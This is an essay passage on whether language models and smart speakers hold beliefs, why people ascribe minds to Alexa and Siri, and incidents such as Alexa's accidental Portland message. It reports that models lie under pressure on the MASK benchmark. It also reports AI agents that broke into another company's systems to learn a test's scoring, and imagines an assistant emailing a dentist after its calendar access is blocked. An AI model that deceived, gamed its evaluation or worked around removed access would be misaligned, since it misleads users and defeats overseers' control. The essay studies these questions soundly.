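### Aiming at the next word or at the truth

Some philosophers think that nothing in a language model could be a belief, whatever these experiments found. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for having true beliefs, but keeping track of the truth helped them do it. Likewise, keeping track of how the world is might help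 a model predict text about it. This is a good reply, but it shows only that prediction doesn't rule out belief.

People who argue that language models have beliefs often start from what the models seem to know. On this argument, a model can tell us that the capital of France is Paris, so it knows this, and whatever knows something also believes it. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defended a similar argument in 2025, and Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein treated language models as serious candidates for having minds in 2024. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, think that this short version is too quick, because something can give us information without knowing it. We can learn the capital of France from a dictionary, and which animals passed by from their tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows these things.

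Hofweber and colleagues then raise a different objection, which applies even if a model does represent the world. Someone who imagines that he is the head chef of a French restaurant has a representation, but it is only a mistake if he believes it and it isn't true, because beliefs are supposed to be true. The internal states of a language model trained only to predict text are supposed to help it predict text. If a simple, inaccurate picture of the world predicted text better than an accurate one, the inaccurate picture would serve that purpose better. The researchers therefore conclude that models with only this first stage of training don't generally have beliefs.

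The assistants that people use have had more training than that. Companies reward them for answers that human raters prefer, partly because the answers are true, and Hofweber and colleagues think that this training can give internal states the function of being true. They admit that raters reward answers that seem true to them, which aren't always true. A model's states could also acquire this function through a camera that ties them to what is in front of it, or through training on text that somebody chose for its accuracy. This argument applies Dretske and Millikan's reasoning to training and has the same consequence, so two models with identical weights could differ in whether they have beliefs if one got those weights by accident.

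Ann's lamp entry meets the standard of aiming at the truth more easily than a language model does. Its designers put it there to match the lamp, so it fails at its only function when it reads ON and the lamp is off. Aiming at the truth therefore can't be what distinguishes a belief from a record. At most, it is a further requirement for states that already have the flexible use the lamp entry lacks.

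Hofweber and colleagues also propose using the probabilities a model gives to its next words to measure how strongly it believes a claim. They would ask the model whether the claim is true, then divide the total probability of answers that agree by the total for answers that agree or disagree. If a model gives 0.6 to answers like "yes", 0.2 to answers like "no" and 0.2 to evasions, its degree of belief is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. This doesn't depend on which answer the model happens to print. But it still measures what the model is inclined to say, and Hofweber and colleagues note that it wouldn't work for a model that had learned to lie.

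### Which thing would hold the belief?

When a language-model assistant advises against carrot soup because of the diet of Ann's sister Ruth, whatever used that information must include more than the model's weights, because the weights stay the same during the conversation. A thousand other people may be using the same weights at that moment, with assistants that have no information about Ruth.

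Smolin and Wilder list the candidates for the believer that philosophers such as David Chalmers (2025) and Beckmann and Butlin (2026) have distinguished: the underlying model, a single running conversation, or something in between, such as the model while it plays a particular character. Smolin and Wilder suggest that experiments can help to choose among these. They let a model reason about a case for a while, then ran several separate continuations from the same point and compared the degrees of belief. Because a model's opinion can shift with the reasoning it writes, it is sometimes more useful to ascribe the opinion to the conversation than to the model.

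The experiments on implanted facts suggest that what holds a belief can differ from one belief to another. A model trained on 40,000 documents about hot ovens carries the claim about cakes into every conversation, so the model itself is the natural candidate for holding that belief. A claim in the prompt lasts only until the conversation ends. An assistant could save a note about Ruth and load it into later conversations, but the note by itself would be a record like the lamp entry. It could work as a belief only in a conversation where the assistant read and used it.

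Role-play complicates this further. Someone could ask an assistant to play a Victorian cook who is certain that cakes need a very hot oven, and its answers might fit that belief very well. We could describe the character as a believer who is wrong about cakes, or the model as a believer that represents the false belief without holding it, as a novelist does. A tester could then end the role-play and ask for a cake recipe to bake that evening. If the oven temperature went back to 350°F, that would favour the second description, though it could also mean that one character had replaced another.

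A product's name may not refer to any of these. Alexa+ uses models from more than one company, so two questions asked in one evening could go to different networks. The voice and manner would be the same, and the saved notes about Ann's family might be too. If one network had learned that cakes bake at 350 °F and the other had learned 450 °F, there would be no single answer to what Alexa believes about cakes, unless the belief belongs to the character that both networks play.

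## Why do people attribute beliefs and intentions to assistants?

People don't wait to find out what could hold a belief before they ascribe one to Alexa. Suppose Ann asks her speaker to turn off all the lights, and it skips one because the entry for that lamp wrongly says OFF. She tells her son, "It thinks the lamp's already off." She could mean several things by this:

- It may be only a handy phrase, like saying that a car doesn't want to start.
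- She may be using the phrase to predict the speaker. If it "thinks" the lamp is off, it will probably skip the lamp again tonight. This is Dennett's intentional stance, and Ann can take it without any view about what is inside the speaker.
- She may sincerely think that the speaker has a mind, and that it has a thought about the lamp.

Researchers often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another, so the details of each study matter.

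### "She" and "it"

What people say about assistants is the easiest evidence to collect. Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, in *Alexa, Google, Siri*, gathered 39,123 English-language reviews and forum posts in March 2021, when all three assistants were scripted. They used software to find the pronouns referring to each one. "She" or "her" made up 70 to 77 per cent of the pronouns for Alexa, depending on the website, and 81 per cent for Siri. People mostly called Google Assistant "it" (55 per cent of pronouns in app reviews and 80 per cent on a forum).

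The pronoun "she" is weak evidence that users personify an assistant, although Abercrombie and colleagues treat it as a sign that they do. Sailors call a ship "she" without thinking it has beliefs. Comparing products is more informative. People called Google Assistant "it" even though it also had a female voice by default, so the voice alone can't explain the choice of pronoun. The reason is probably that "Google Assistant" isn't a person's name.

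The assistants' statements about themselves seem to have mattered less. Abercrombie and colleagues put 100 personal questions to each assistant, such as "Do you have a big family?" Two researchers marked a reply as human-like if it displayed sentience or claimed an activity that only people engage in. They marked 47 per cent of Google Assistant's replies this way, 22 per cent of Alexa's and 12 per cent of Siri's. Google Assistant, which gave the most human-like replies, was also the assistant that people most often called "it". The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, and Siri scored low partly because it gave the same stock apology to more than half of the questions.

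Apple told developers not to call Siri "she", but most users did anyway. Amazon was less consistent, writing in its branding guidelines that Alexa "isn't a person, but she has a persona".

### A song called "Umbrella"

How people predict and explain an assistant's behavior reveals more about whether they attribute beliefs to it than the pronouns they use. In *Mentalistic stances towards AI systems*, Larghi and Datteri imagine that John asks a smart speaker for Rihanna's "Umbrella" and it plays Bob Dylan's "Visions of Johanna". John might decide that the speaker believes Dylan's song is called "Umbrella", or that it believes he wanted to hear Dylan. But he might also think that the speaker converted his speech into the wrong words, or that it got the words right but its search returned the wrong song.

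Larghi and Datteri count the explanations about sound and search as attributing a mind too, because these explanations describe internal representations and the steps for processing them, as cognitive scientists do when they study people. They admit that a critic could call this Dennett's design stance under another name. The critic would have a point, because Ann's lamp entry is a representation, and an owner can suspect that it is out of date without crediting her speaker with a mind.

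Psychologists have mostly studied these choices with robots, often using a questionnaire that Marchesi and colleagues published in 2019. A questionnaire can record which explanation a person prefers, but not whether they use it to make predictions.

Dietz, Outa and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of AI Mind*, did ask for a prediction. They showed 57 adults some videos of a man named Scotty. Half the videos had him talking to two women in different rooms, both named Paisia. The others replaced the women with two smart speakers, also both named Paisia. The script was the same for women and speakers:

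1. In the office, Scotty tells Paisia that his favourite song is "The Wheels on the Bus", and Paisia plays it.
2. In the dining room, he tells the other Paisia that his favourite is actually "The Itsy Bitsy Spider", and that Paisia plays it.
3. He goes back to the office and asks the first Paisia to play his favourite song.

The video stopped there, and the adults had to say which song would come next. Most of those who had watched the women expected "The Wheels on the Bus", because nobody had told the first woman about the change. Most of those who had watched the speakers expected "The Itsy Bitsy Spider".

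Adults therefore don't simply apply their expectations of people to smart speakers. They seem to know that two speakers in one house can share information. Dietz and colleagues describe this as expecting the speakers to share a "belief", with the word in quotation marks. But someone who thought both speakers used the same database would make the same prediction without attributing any belief to them. Owning several speakers made no detectable difference, but only 13 of the 57 adults owned more than one, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

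Children answered differently when Dietz and colleagues ran the same task with 131 three- to eight-year-olds. By age five, they expected each speaker to go by what Scotty had told it, as they did with the women. Dietz and colleagues suggest that children at first use their understanding of people to make sense of these devices.

A simpler possible explanation is that children think of a speaker as something that stores what people tell it, like a notebook. If Scotty had written one song in a notebook in the office and another in a notebook in the dining room, the office notebook would still contain the first song. A child who thinks of the speaker this way would therefore give the same answer as a child who thinks it has a mind of its own. A version of the task with two voice recorders could help tell these children apart.

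### What children say when researchers ask

In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) interviewed 127 children aged four to eleven in the north-eastern United States about whether devices think and feel. The devices were Alexa, the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, and Nao, a robot with a face, arms and legs. The children's answers fell into three groups, about having experiences, having a mind, and deserving moral treatment.

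According to Dietz and colleagues' summary of the results, children thought that Alexa could think and feel but not get hungry, while Roomba had physical experiences but no mental states. This roughly matches what the machines do, since only Alexa talks and only Roomba moves around. Children also said that Alexa could choose to speak, according to Duke University, where one of the researchers works.

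Some of the questions are hard to interpret. Flanagan and colleagues described Alexa saying something that made a person cry, and asked whether it did this on purpose. They point out that a machine doing something "on purpose" may mean only that it did what it was designed to do, so they also asked whether Alexa could have chosen to do something else. Hitting raises a similar problem: in Duke University's report, Flanagan wonders whether children think hitting such a device is morally wrong, or just that it belongs to somebody and might break.

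Festerling, Siraj and Malmberg (2022), in *Exploring children's exposure to voice assistants and their ontological conceptualizations of life*, surveyed 143 American children aged seven to eleven online, each with a parent. The children saw pictures of nine kinds of thing and ticked the ones that fitted each of fifteen descriptions. Five descriptions concerned intelligence, such as being able to calculate, learn or remember; five concerned psychology, such as feeling happy or sad, feeling pain, or making a decision; and five concerned biology, such as being alive or growing. The table gives the average number of ticks, out of five in each group, for seven of the nine kinds of thing.

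| | Intelligence | Psychology | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.91 | 3.83 | 3.73 |
| Cats | 1.07 | 2.48 | 3.32 |
| Smartphones | 2.48 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Computers | 2.11 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Humanoid robots | 2.01 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Voice assistants | 1.87 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Dolls | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Children ticked fewer intelligence descriptions for voice assistants than for smartphones, so they don't need to hear a voice to call a machine clever. These ticks are also weak evidence that children attribute minds to machines, since one description was being able to remember tomorrow what somebody said today, which a list of alarms can do. The psychology descriptions are more relevant, and for voice assistants children ticked fewer than one of the five on average.

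The figures for humans cast doubt on the quality of the answers. All five biology descriptions (being alive, growing, needing food and water, moving by themselves and dying when old) apply to people, yet humans averaged only 3.73. Some children must have failed to tick boxes that they should have, even though Festerling and colleagues had already excluded 137 of the 280 responses for reasons such as answering too quickly.

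### A chatbot and a teacher

In more recent work on language models, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) questioned 37 children aged six to ten about a chatbot called SmartBot and a human teacher, Ms Shelby (*Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*). The children first watched an experimenter type a request for a story about outer space and SmartBot produce one. They then answered the same eight yes-or-no questions about each.

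Four questions about agency asked whether SmartBot and Ms Shelby each choose to do things, make decisions, think for themselves, and always give correct information. Children said yes to 43 per cent of these for SmartBot and 46 per cent for Ms Shelby, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other four questions, about experience, asked whether each one is alive, has feelings, has friends, and can feel offended. Children said yes to 26 per cent of these for SmartBot and 54 per cent for Ms Shelby.

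These scores do not establish that children see as much agency in a chatbot as in a person. Any teacher thinks and makes decisions, so a score of 46 per cent for Ms Shelby suggests that something was wrong with the measure. One fault is the question about correct information, because a child who knows that teachers make mistakes should answer no. Ms Shelby was also a character in the researchers' story rather than someone the children knew. And 37 children are too few to show that two scores are the same.

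About 95 per cent of the children said that SmartBot wasn't alive, and only 22 per cent said that it had feelings, but about half said that it could think for itself. Evidently, many children don't believe that something must be alive to think. Langer and colleagues note a similar result from an earlier study, in which children aged four to eight attributed about as much agency to a smart speaker as to a person in the room, but less capacity for experience.

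We can't tell from these studies whether people attribute beliefs and intentions more to language-model assistants than to scripted ones. Half of the children in Langer's study said that SmartBot thinks for itself, while those in Festerling's study ticked few psychological items for voice assistants, but the questions, ages and methods differed. A fair comparison would keep the device, voice and name the same and change only the software. Amazon's Echo speakers now come close to allowing this, since one can run the scripted Alexa while an identical one runs Alexa+. Researchers would still have to assign the versions to families at random, because people who choose to upgrade may already think differently about Alexa.

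### Do children grow out of it?

Findings on age are mixed. Flanagan and colleagues found that older children attributed fewer features of an agent to the devices than younger children did. Langer and colleagues found no link with age, though their sample of 37 was probably too small to detect a weak one. Festerling and colleagues found that children aged nine to eleven attributed more intelligence to voice assistants than children aged seven and eight did.

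The findings may disagree partly because the researchers asked different questions. As children get older, they may become less willing to say that Alexa has feelings and learn more about what it can calculate and store. They would then score lower on Flanagan's questions and higher on Festerling's questions about intelligence.

Growing up with voice assistants seems to make little difference. Festerling and colleagues scored each child's exposure from 0 to 7, with points for things like using an assistant regularly or having one in the bedroom. Children with more exposure ticked slightly more psychology items for technology in general, but exposure explained only 3 per cent of the variation. The children's attitudes to technology explained 14 per cent of the variation in how many intelligence items they ticked. Neither result establishes causation. For example, parents who chat with their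 devices might both buy more of them and pass on the habit of talking about them as people.

Trusting an assistant's answers is different from thinking it has a mind. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, found that children aged four to six would rather ask a voice assistant science questions than ask another child or a teacher, and that they preferred its explanations too. A child can likewise trust a thermometer over her friend's guess without thinking that the thermometer believes anything.

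### Voices, names and jokes

The most common explanation is that assistants have voices, and until recently nearly every voice anyone heard belonged to a person. Festerling and Siraj (2021), in *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, cite Clifford Nass and Scott Brave's view that human brains evolved to link voices with people and to act quickly on that link. On this view, Ann reacts to her speaker as if it were a person before she has thought about what it is. That could explain why she says "thank you" to it, but not why she would still attribute thoughts to it after reflection.

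A voice and a name also make many programs seem like one character. Natale (2020), in *To believe in Siri*, describes how separate systems recognise speech, work out replies and search for information, while the user hears a single assistant that always sounds the same. In 2011 Apple told users to talk to Siri "as you would to a person". Natale thinks users fill in the rest of the character from what they associate with a voice of that sex, accent and class.

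Scripted jokes give this character a point of view. Abercrombie and colleagues recorded Google Assistant claiming to be stuck inside a device, then adding that it was only kidding and liked it in there. A writer at Google wrote that joke, but it is phrased as a report of someone's likes, and the only thing "I" could refer to is the assistant. Even an apology such as "I don't have an answer for that" implies a speaker in the same way, though the template could have read "No answer found".

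What people hear about a machine can also affect how they see it. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed children aged six to nine pictures of four robots that differed only in colour. They told the children that one robot could understand things with its mind, one could feel things like love, one could feel things like hunger, and one could do none of these. In their first study, 95 children rated how similar each robot was to "kids like you" on a scale from 0 to 3. The robot that could understand things averaged 1.96, and the robot with no mental capacities averaged 0.39. Children also wanted much more to be friends with the robots described as having some kind of mind. Because the researchers told the children what each robot's mind could do, the study doesn't show what children would assume on their own. But children at home also hear descriptions of Alexa,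 from advertisements, parents and Alexa itself.

Other causes lie in the user's situation. Festerling and Siraj mention evidence that people treat technology as more human-like when they want company or a sense of control. An unpredictable device threatens it. Ann's speaker can handle "Wake me at seven" but not "Wake me when the rain stops". She has never seen the list of intents that would explain why, so "It didn't understand me" is the best explanation she has. McCarthy would find this explanation useful because Ann can't see the mechanism.

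This explanation predicts that people will attribute fewer beliefs to a device once they have another workable account of what it does. The adults in Dietz's study fit the prediction, because they seemed to know about shared data and used that knowledge. Larghi and Datteri add that words like "data" and "memory" are now part of everyday speech, so more people may have such an account. Language models could reverse this trend, since even their developers can't point to the lines of code behind a reply.

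### Playing along

All these causes could lead people to believe that an assistant has beliefs and intentions, but they could equally lead people to pretend that it does. Weizenbaum thought that his secretary was deluded when she asked to be alone with ELIZA. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, doubts this. The secretary had watched Weizenbaum work on the program for months. If she had believed that it was an intelligent being, she should also have believed that she was among the first people to meet a new form of life and that it was mainly interested in her relationships, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. Mallory finds it more likely that she was typing about private matters and didn't want a colleague to watch.

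Mallory proposes instead that people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe, in the philosopher Kendall Walton's sense. In these games, a real object serves as a prop, and facts about the prop determine what the players should imagine. If a child's doll falls in a puddle, the baby is wet in the game. When ELIZA prints "Who else in your family takes care of you", the text is the prop, and the user imagines that a therapist has asked her a question.

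A game like this can still teach people about the world. Mallory borrows Walton's example of telling someone that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. The listener learns where to find Crotone on a map without having to believe that Italy is a boot. Similarly, Ann can say "Siri says the film's at eight" and get to the cinema on time. On Mallory's account, Siri says this only within the game, but the time is right because of how the system gets its information.

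In a related view, Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer regard social robots as depictions of social agents, much as a puppet depicts a character. People watching a ventriloquist can talk to the dummy, laugh at its rudeness and feel sorry for it while knowing that the ventriloquist is speaking. If we extend the idea to a smart speaker, Ann is talking to a character that Amazon's writers and engineers created, and she can respond to the character without being mistaken about the device.

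Mallory argues that the explanation must be either make-believe or delusion on a possibly unprecedented scale, and that make-believe is more plausible. This leaves out other possibilities. Natale points out that voice assistants don't require users to decide whether they are talking to a machine or a person, so many users may never have formed a view. Schwitzgebel would allow that some are in between believing and not believing. And when Ann says "It thinks the lamp's already off", she may just be making a prediction, without imagining a character. Mallory does accept that some people are deluded, and mentions the controversy over Google's language model LaMDA.

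The pretence account is harder to apply to children. Festerling and Siraj cite evidence that even young children who treat a toy as a person know that they are imagining it. But children rarely see their parents talk to a doll, whereas they often see them ask Alexa a question and act on the answer. A child could reasonably conclude that talking to Alexa isn't a game. Festerling and Siraj therefore reject both the idea that children are merely confused and the idea that they are merely pretending.

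### Catching someone pretending

People's emotional reactions to an assistant don't show whether they believe it has feelings or are only pretending it does. Festerling and Siraj describe research in which people insulted a voice assistant and sometimes felt guilty when it gave a sympathetic reply. They might have felt guilty because they believed they had hurt it, but people also cry when a character dies in a play, even though they know the death isn't real.

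Mallory's argument about the secretary suggests a better test. A belief affects what else a person believes and does, whereas make-believe has little effect outside the game. If Ann shouts at her speaker and then says it is sulking, a researcher could offer her ten pounds for correctly predicting whether it will set her next alarm. If she predicts that it will, she probably doesn't believe it is sulking. Hesitating over the prediction, or apologising to the speaker when she thinks nobody can hear, would be better evidence of a sincere belief than any number of remarks about its moods.

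Larghi and Datteri also want experiments on what people do, since a man who yells "You did not understand my request!" may be speaking figuratively. For example, if John hears the wrong song and repeats his request slowly and closer to the microphone, he probably thinks the speaker misheard him. If he instead explains to it that "Umbrella" is by Rihanna, and expects it to get the song right from then on, he is treating the error as a false belief that he can correct.

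Researchers could also show Ann how the speaker works, including the list of intents, the lamp's entry and the template for each reply, and see how she responds. If she had been pretending, she would have no belief to revise and could go on saying that the speaker thinks the lamp is off. If she had believed that it had a mind like hers, she ought to have doubts. However, she might also understand every detail and still sincerely attribute the belief, as McCarthy did with his thermostat. The researchers would then have to ask her what she thinks a belief is.

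## What goes wrong when the attribution is mistaken?

If Ann says her speaker is sulking but still relies on it to wake her, her remark does no harm. A mistaken attribution matters more when people use it to predict what a device will do, or to decide whom to blame for what it did. People did both after two incidents involving Alexa.

### The message from Portland

In May 2018, a woman in Portland, Oregon, identified only as Danielle, got a call from one of her husband's employees in Seattle. He said she was being hacked and told her to unplug her Alexa devices. He had received a recording of a conversation in her house about hardwood floors. Danielle told the Seattle station KIRO-TV that she and her husband used to joke that the devices were listening to them. She unplugged them all and said she would never plug one in again "because I can't trust it".

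Amazon (2018) explained the incident in a letter to two American senators:

1. A word in the conversation sounded like the wake word, so the Echo woke up.
2. The system interpreted the talk that followed as a request to send a message, and the device asked aloud, "To whom?"
3. The system matched more of the conversation to a name in the contact list, and the device asked whether that name was right.
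4. The system interpreted something else in the conversation as "right", and the message went out.

Sending a message works here like any other intent. The recipient is a slot, and "To whom?" is the prompt for filling it.

If the speaker had wanted to expose the couple, we might expect it to choose a more revealing conversation than one about flooring, and to look for another way to expose them if it could no longer send messages. If Amazon's explanation is right, such accidents will happen when people talk near a device without noticing its questions, and will stop if messaging is off. Amazon offered to disable messaging on Danielle's account and leave her heating and light controls working, which is a sensible remedy if the device misheard a trigger but would be a poor one if it wanted to inform on her.

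The four misreadings can happen in a row without any intention behind them. Suppose each happens once in 100 opportunities. If they are independent, all four will happen in a row once in 100⁴, or 100 million. Amazon wrote that customers talk to Alexa billions of times a month, so we should expect even very unlikely errors to happen occasionally. Real misreadings aren't independent, because the same background talk can cause all of them, and this can make the sequence more likely. Amazon knew of fewer than ten complaints about conversations that Alexa had mistaken for a request to send a message.

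Danielle disputed part of Amazon's account, saying that the device never told her aloud that it was about to send anything. She may not have heard the questions, or the device may not have asked them, in which case Amazon's account is wrong at two points. Either way, the disagreement is about what the software did, and engineers can look for the answer in its logs.

We blame the device if we think it meant to send the message, and a hacker if we accept the employee's guess. Amazon's explanation implies that Amazon is responsible. Its letter presents the confirmation question as a safeguard, but the system accepted the confirmation from the same background conversation that had set off the request. A tap on a phone screen would have been an independent check. Amazon also made Alexa the subject of much of its account ("Alexa heard", "Alexa again asked"), which makes it easy to forget that engineers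 decided what would count as a yes.

It was reasonable for Danielle to unplug the devices on either explanation, because people can stop relying on a faulty device, as they would a faulty lock, without thinking it betrayed them. The law professor Ryan Calo told the Associated Press (2018) that such a glitch was unlikely but would leave customers feeling less in control of their devices.

### Reasons to vote for Harris

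In a video that spread online in early September 2024, a woman asked Alexa why she should vote for Donald Trump. Alexa replied that it could not promote a specific party or candidate. When she then asked about Kamala Harris, it called Harris "a strong candidate with a proven track record of accomplishments". Fact-checkers whose report appeared on KGW confirmed that Alexa had given such answers. When they tried several Echo devices on 6 September, Alexa refused to answer either question.

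Politicians suspected a motive. Senator Lindsey Graham wrote to Amazon's chief executive that the answers suggested its technology was interfering in the election in favor of one candidate (Graham, 2024). Jim Jordan, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, wrote that Amazon might be "selectively censoring" election information, according to Fox Business (*Rep. Jim Jordan requests Amazon briefing over Alexa's Trump censorship*). Amazon called the answers an error and said that Alexa had no political opinions.

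Two news reports explain the error in more detail. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* relies on one unnamed source familiar with Amazon's briefing to the committee's staff. According to this source, Amazon had written "manual overrides", or prepared refusals, for questions about voting for Trump or Joe Biden, but not for Harris because so few people asked about her. Between 21 July, when she entered the race, and 2 September, Alexa received 14,000 requests for reasons to vote for Trump and 225 for Harris. The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024) used internal documents to trace the Harris answer to Info LLM, apparently a language model, which Amazon had added in late 2023 to improve Alexa's accuracy. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns the newspaper.

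If these reports are right, the refusal came from a script and the praise from a component whose answer nobody had prepared. The best evidence against a political motive is that, according to the source, Alexa refused to recommend Biden, as it did for Trump. If Alexa or Amazon favoured Democrats, we would expect Alexa to have recommended him too. We could still suppose that they favoured Harris alone, but then we would be choosing the preference to fit the answers we already have.

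Other evidence is less decisive. Alexa also gave several reasons when asked "Why should I not vote for Donald Trump?", and Amazon's staff had to block that answer separately. A system that opposed Trump would do this, but so would one whose prepared refusal didn't cover the word "not". Asking why not to vote for Harris would have been a better test, because a system that supported her would avoid the question and one with a missing override would answer it. The answers also varied by device, and some served no obvious political aim. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers* describes an Echo Show that answered the question about Trump with the date of the 2020 election, and the one about Harris with a remark about who would win Alaska.

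The missing override explains why Alexa answered one question and refused the other, but not why the answer was so flattering. The user had asked for reasons to vote for Harris, so a favourable answer was to be expected, though a language model can also pick up a political slant from its training text. To find out whether a slant contributed, Amazon would have to remove both refusals and compare the answers.

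The two explanations also lead to different accusations against Amazon. If its staff wanted Harris to win, they interfered in an election on purpose. If they forgot an override, they were careless. They had already decided that questions about the other candidates needed one, yet they left Harris without it for six weeks. Jordan's questions covered both possibilities. He asked how Amazon had generated the answer and whether it had been in contact with government officials about it. According to Fox Business' source, Amazon apologised, checked its system and added overrides for all candidates.

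### When a script is the wrong explanation

Anyone who thinks of a language model as a list of responses will expect each override to be the last one needed. Overrides work well for a script, which can give only the answers that people have prepared, but a language model can still answer any question that nobody has blocked. Amazon's staff blocked one question about Trump and then had to block another, and users could have kept rewording them.

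The same mistake is more serious if the system can act. Suppose Ann tells a language-model assistant to make sure she catches the nine o'clock train. If she thinks of it as a script with many intents, she will expect it to set an alarm. But it might also move her dentist's appointment and ask her son to walk the dog. If she then blocks its access to her calendar, a script would report an error, but the assistant might email the dentist instead. To foresee the email, Ann has to ask what the assistant is trying to achieve and what it takes to be true, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance.

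METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that a group of AI agents that broke into another company's systems during a test seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Nobody could predict such behaviour by looking for a prepared response. Researchers who attribute an aim to the agents can form an idea of where they might go next. They could also run an experiment like those on rats, by telling the agents how the scoring works and seeing whether they stop trying to find out.

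So neither kind of explanation is a safe default. Danielle would have learned nothing useful by asking what her Echo wanted, but Ann would be unwise not to ask what her new assistant wants.

### Lie or error?

In 2023, Alexa said that the 2020 presidential election had been "stolen by a massive amount of election fraud", according to The Decoder's *Amazon's Alexa cites an unverified source claiming the 2020 election was stolen*. Amazon called this a bug, which leaves open whether it was also a lie.

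*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as saying something you believe to be false, intending the listener to accept it as true. If Alexa only read out retrieved text, it had no belief for the text to contradict, so its statement was an error rather than a lie. A person can still lie through a scripted device. A developer who knows that a heater is dangerous and writes the reply "It's perfectly safe" is lying to everyone who hears it.

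Ren and colleagues built MASK, a test that compares a language model's statements under pressure with its statements when there is no reason to mislead. Each example concerns a checkable claim, such as that the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent (it was 11.4). One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press statement. The researchers also ask about the same fact neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no claims, add two indirect questions. They treat the neutral answers as the model's belief only if the answers agree. A second language model identifies which version of the claim each answer supports, and ordinary code compares the results.

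For the poverty rate, the possible outcomes include these:

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% every time | Below 5% | A lie |
| Below 5% every time | Below 5% | Honest but inaccurate |
| Sometimes above, sometimes below | Below 5% | No belief, so no lie |
| Above 5% every time | Avoids giving a figure | Evasion, which doesn't count as a lie |

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on about 1,500 examples. Among the ten best-known, the share of lies ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are a poor guide to current assistants. The more lasting result is that models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match) but tended to be less honest (−0.60).

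The researchers checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdicts in 86 per cent of them. They also asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its response, confirming or retracting the answer, matched their verdict in 84 per cent of the clear cases. The second result is weaker support than it seems, because a question without pressure is much like the neutral questions the model had already answered.

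MASK measures the conflict between statement and belief much better than it measures intention. Ren and colleagues built the intention to mislead into the situations but did not check whether the model had it. A model that drafts a false press statement might be trying to deceive the public, or it might be writing what a press officer in that position would write. To help tell which, a tester could add to the prompt that every reader already knows the true figure. A model that was trying to deceive should then use the false figure less often, because it would no longer mislead anyone.

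The MASK benchmark also has to assume that the system has beliefs. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six kinds of MASK example, one of which supplies the facts privately in the prompt and asks no neutral questions. Scoring those examples requires assuming that the model believes its prompt, although models often abandon claims from a prompt when someone challenges them.

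Even MASK's neutral questions can't distinguish a system with beliefs from a script. Suppose a shop's scripted assistant answers every question about whether a coat is waterproof with "No", but answers "Why should I buy this coat?" with "It keeps out any rain". By MASK's comparison the assistant has lied, although it has only run two prepared replies, and the liar is whoever wrote the second one. Ren and colleagues accept that a model with no beliefs could not lie. They cite consistent answers as evidence that models have beliefs, and found that larger models answered consistently more often. But the coat assistant also answers the neutral questions consistently, so we need other evidence that a system has beliefs before we call it a liar.

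### An assistant's word

When a friend tells Ann that a film starts at eight, the friend also vouches for the time. If the friend knew the time was wrong, Ann can complain that the friend lied. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for learning from what someone tells us, and many think it requires a speaker who means what she says.

Mallory sets out several reasons for denying that assistants qualify. On some theories, words have meaning because a speaker intends to communicate something by them, and assistants have no such intentions. On others, a speaker's words must be connected to the world by the right chain of causes, or she must follow conventions she could have chosen to break. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a sincere assertion requires the ability to make an insincere one. A speaker must be able to decide whether her words will match her beliefs, and Williams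 thought a machine can't do this.

We can still learn from a machine. Mallory gives the example of asking Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and getting the answer "Ouagadougou". He calls this "quasi-testimony" and compares it to learning from a scientific instrument. We judge a witness by her honesty as well as her knowledge, but with an instrument we only need to ask how reliable it is and in what conditions.

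Mistakenly attributing beliefs to a scripted voice assistant can make a listener overestimate her evidence. Suppose Ann reads on a website that an election was stolen, and her voice assistant then says the same. If she treats the assistant as a second witness, she will become more confident. But if it took its answer from that website, she has only heard the same claim twice. A friend who repeated the claim might have considered whether it was plausible, but a scripted assistant adds no such check unless its developers chose its sources carefully.

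Language models make Williams's condition harder to apply. If MASK detects lies, then some models can say things that don't match what they believe, which is part of what Williams thought a machine lacked. Evidence that a model lies would then, oddly, also make it a better candidate for giving its word. But Williams required a decision to speak sincerely or insincerely, and MASK shows at most that a model's statement differs from its belief.

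A listener can make the opposite mistake by treating a language model like a thermometer, whose errors don't depend on what its owner hopes to read. The model's answers may vary with what the user seems to want, so Ann should consider how she phrased her question as well as how often the assistant is wrong.

### Who is to blame?

Whether a system has beliefs matters less for deciding if it can be blamed than for deciding if it can lie. A dog that bites the postman because it takes him for a burglar may well have a false belief, but we hold the owner responsible. We usually think an adult deserves blame only if she could understand that what she did was wrong and could have acted on that understanding. An assistant might have beliefs about train times and calendars without meeting either requirement.

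Even good evidence that an assistant had beliefs would not excuse the company that made it. Jessica Dai (2024), cited in Ibrahim and Cheng's *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025), argues that treating AI as an agent capable of moral decisions makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for the harm it does. "Alexa misheard" is a harmless description of the Portland incident, but a poor answer to who should have prevented it.

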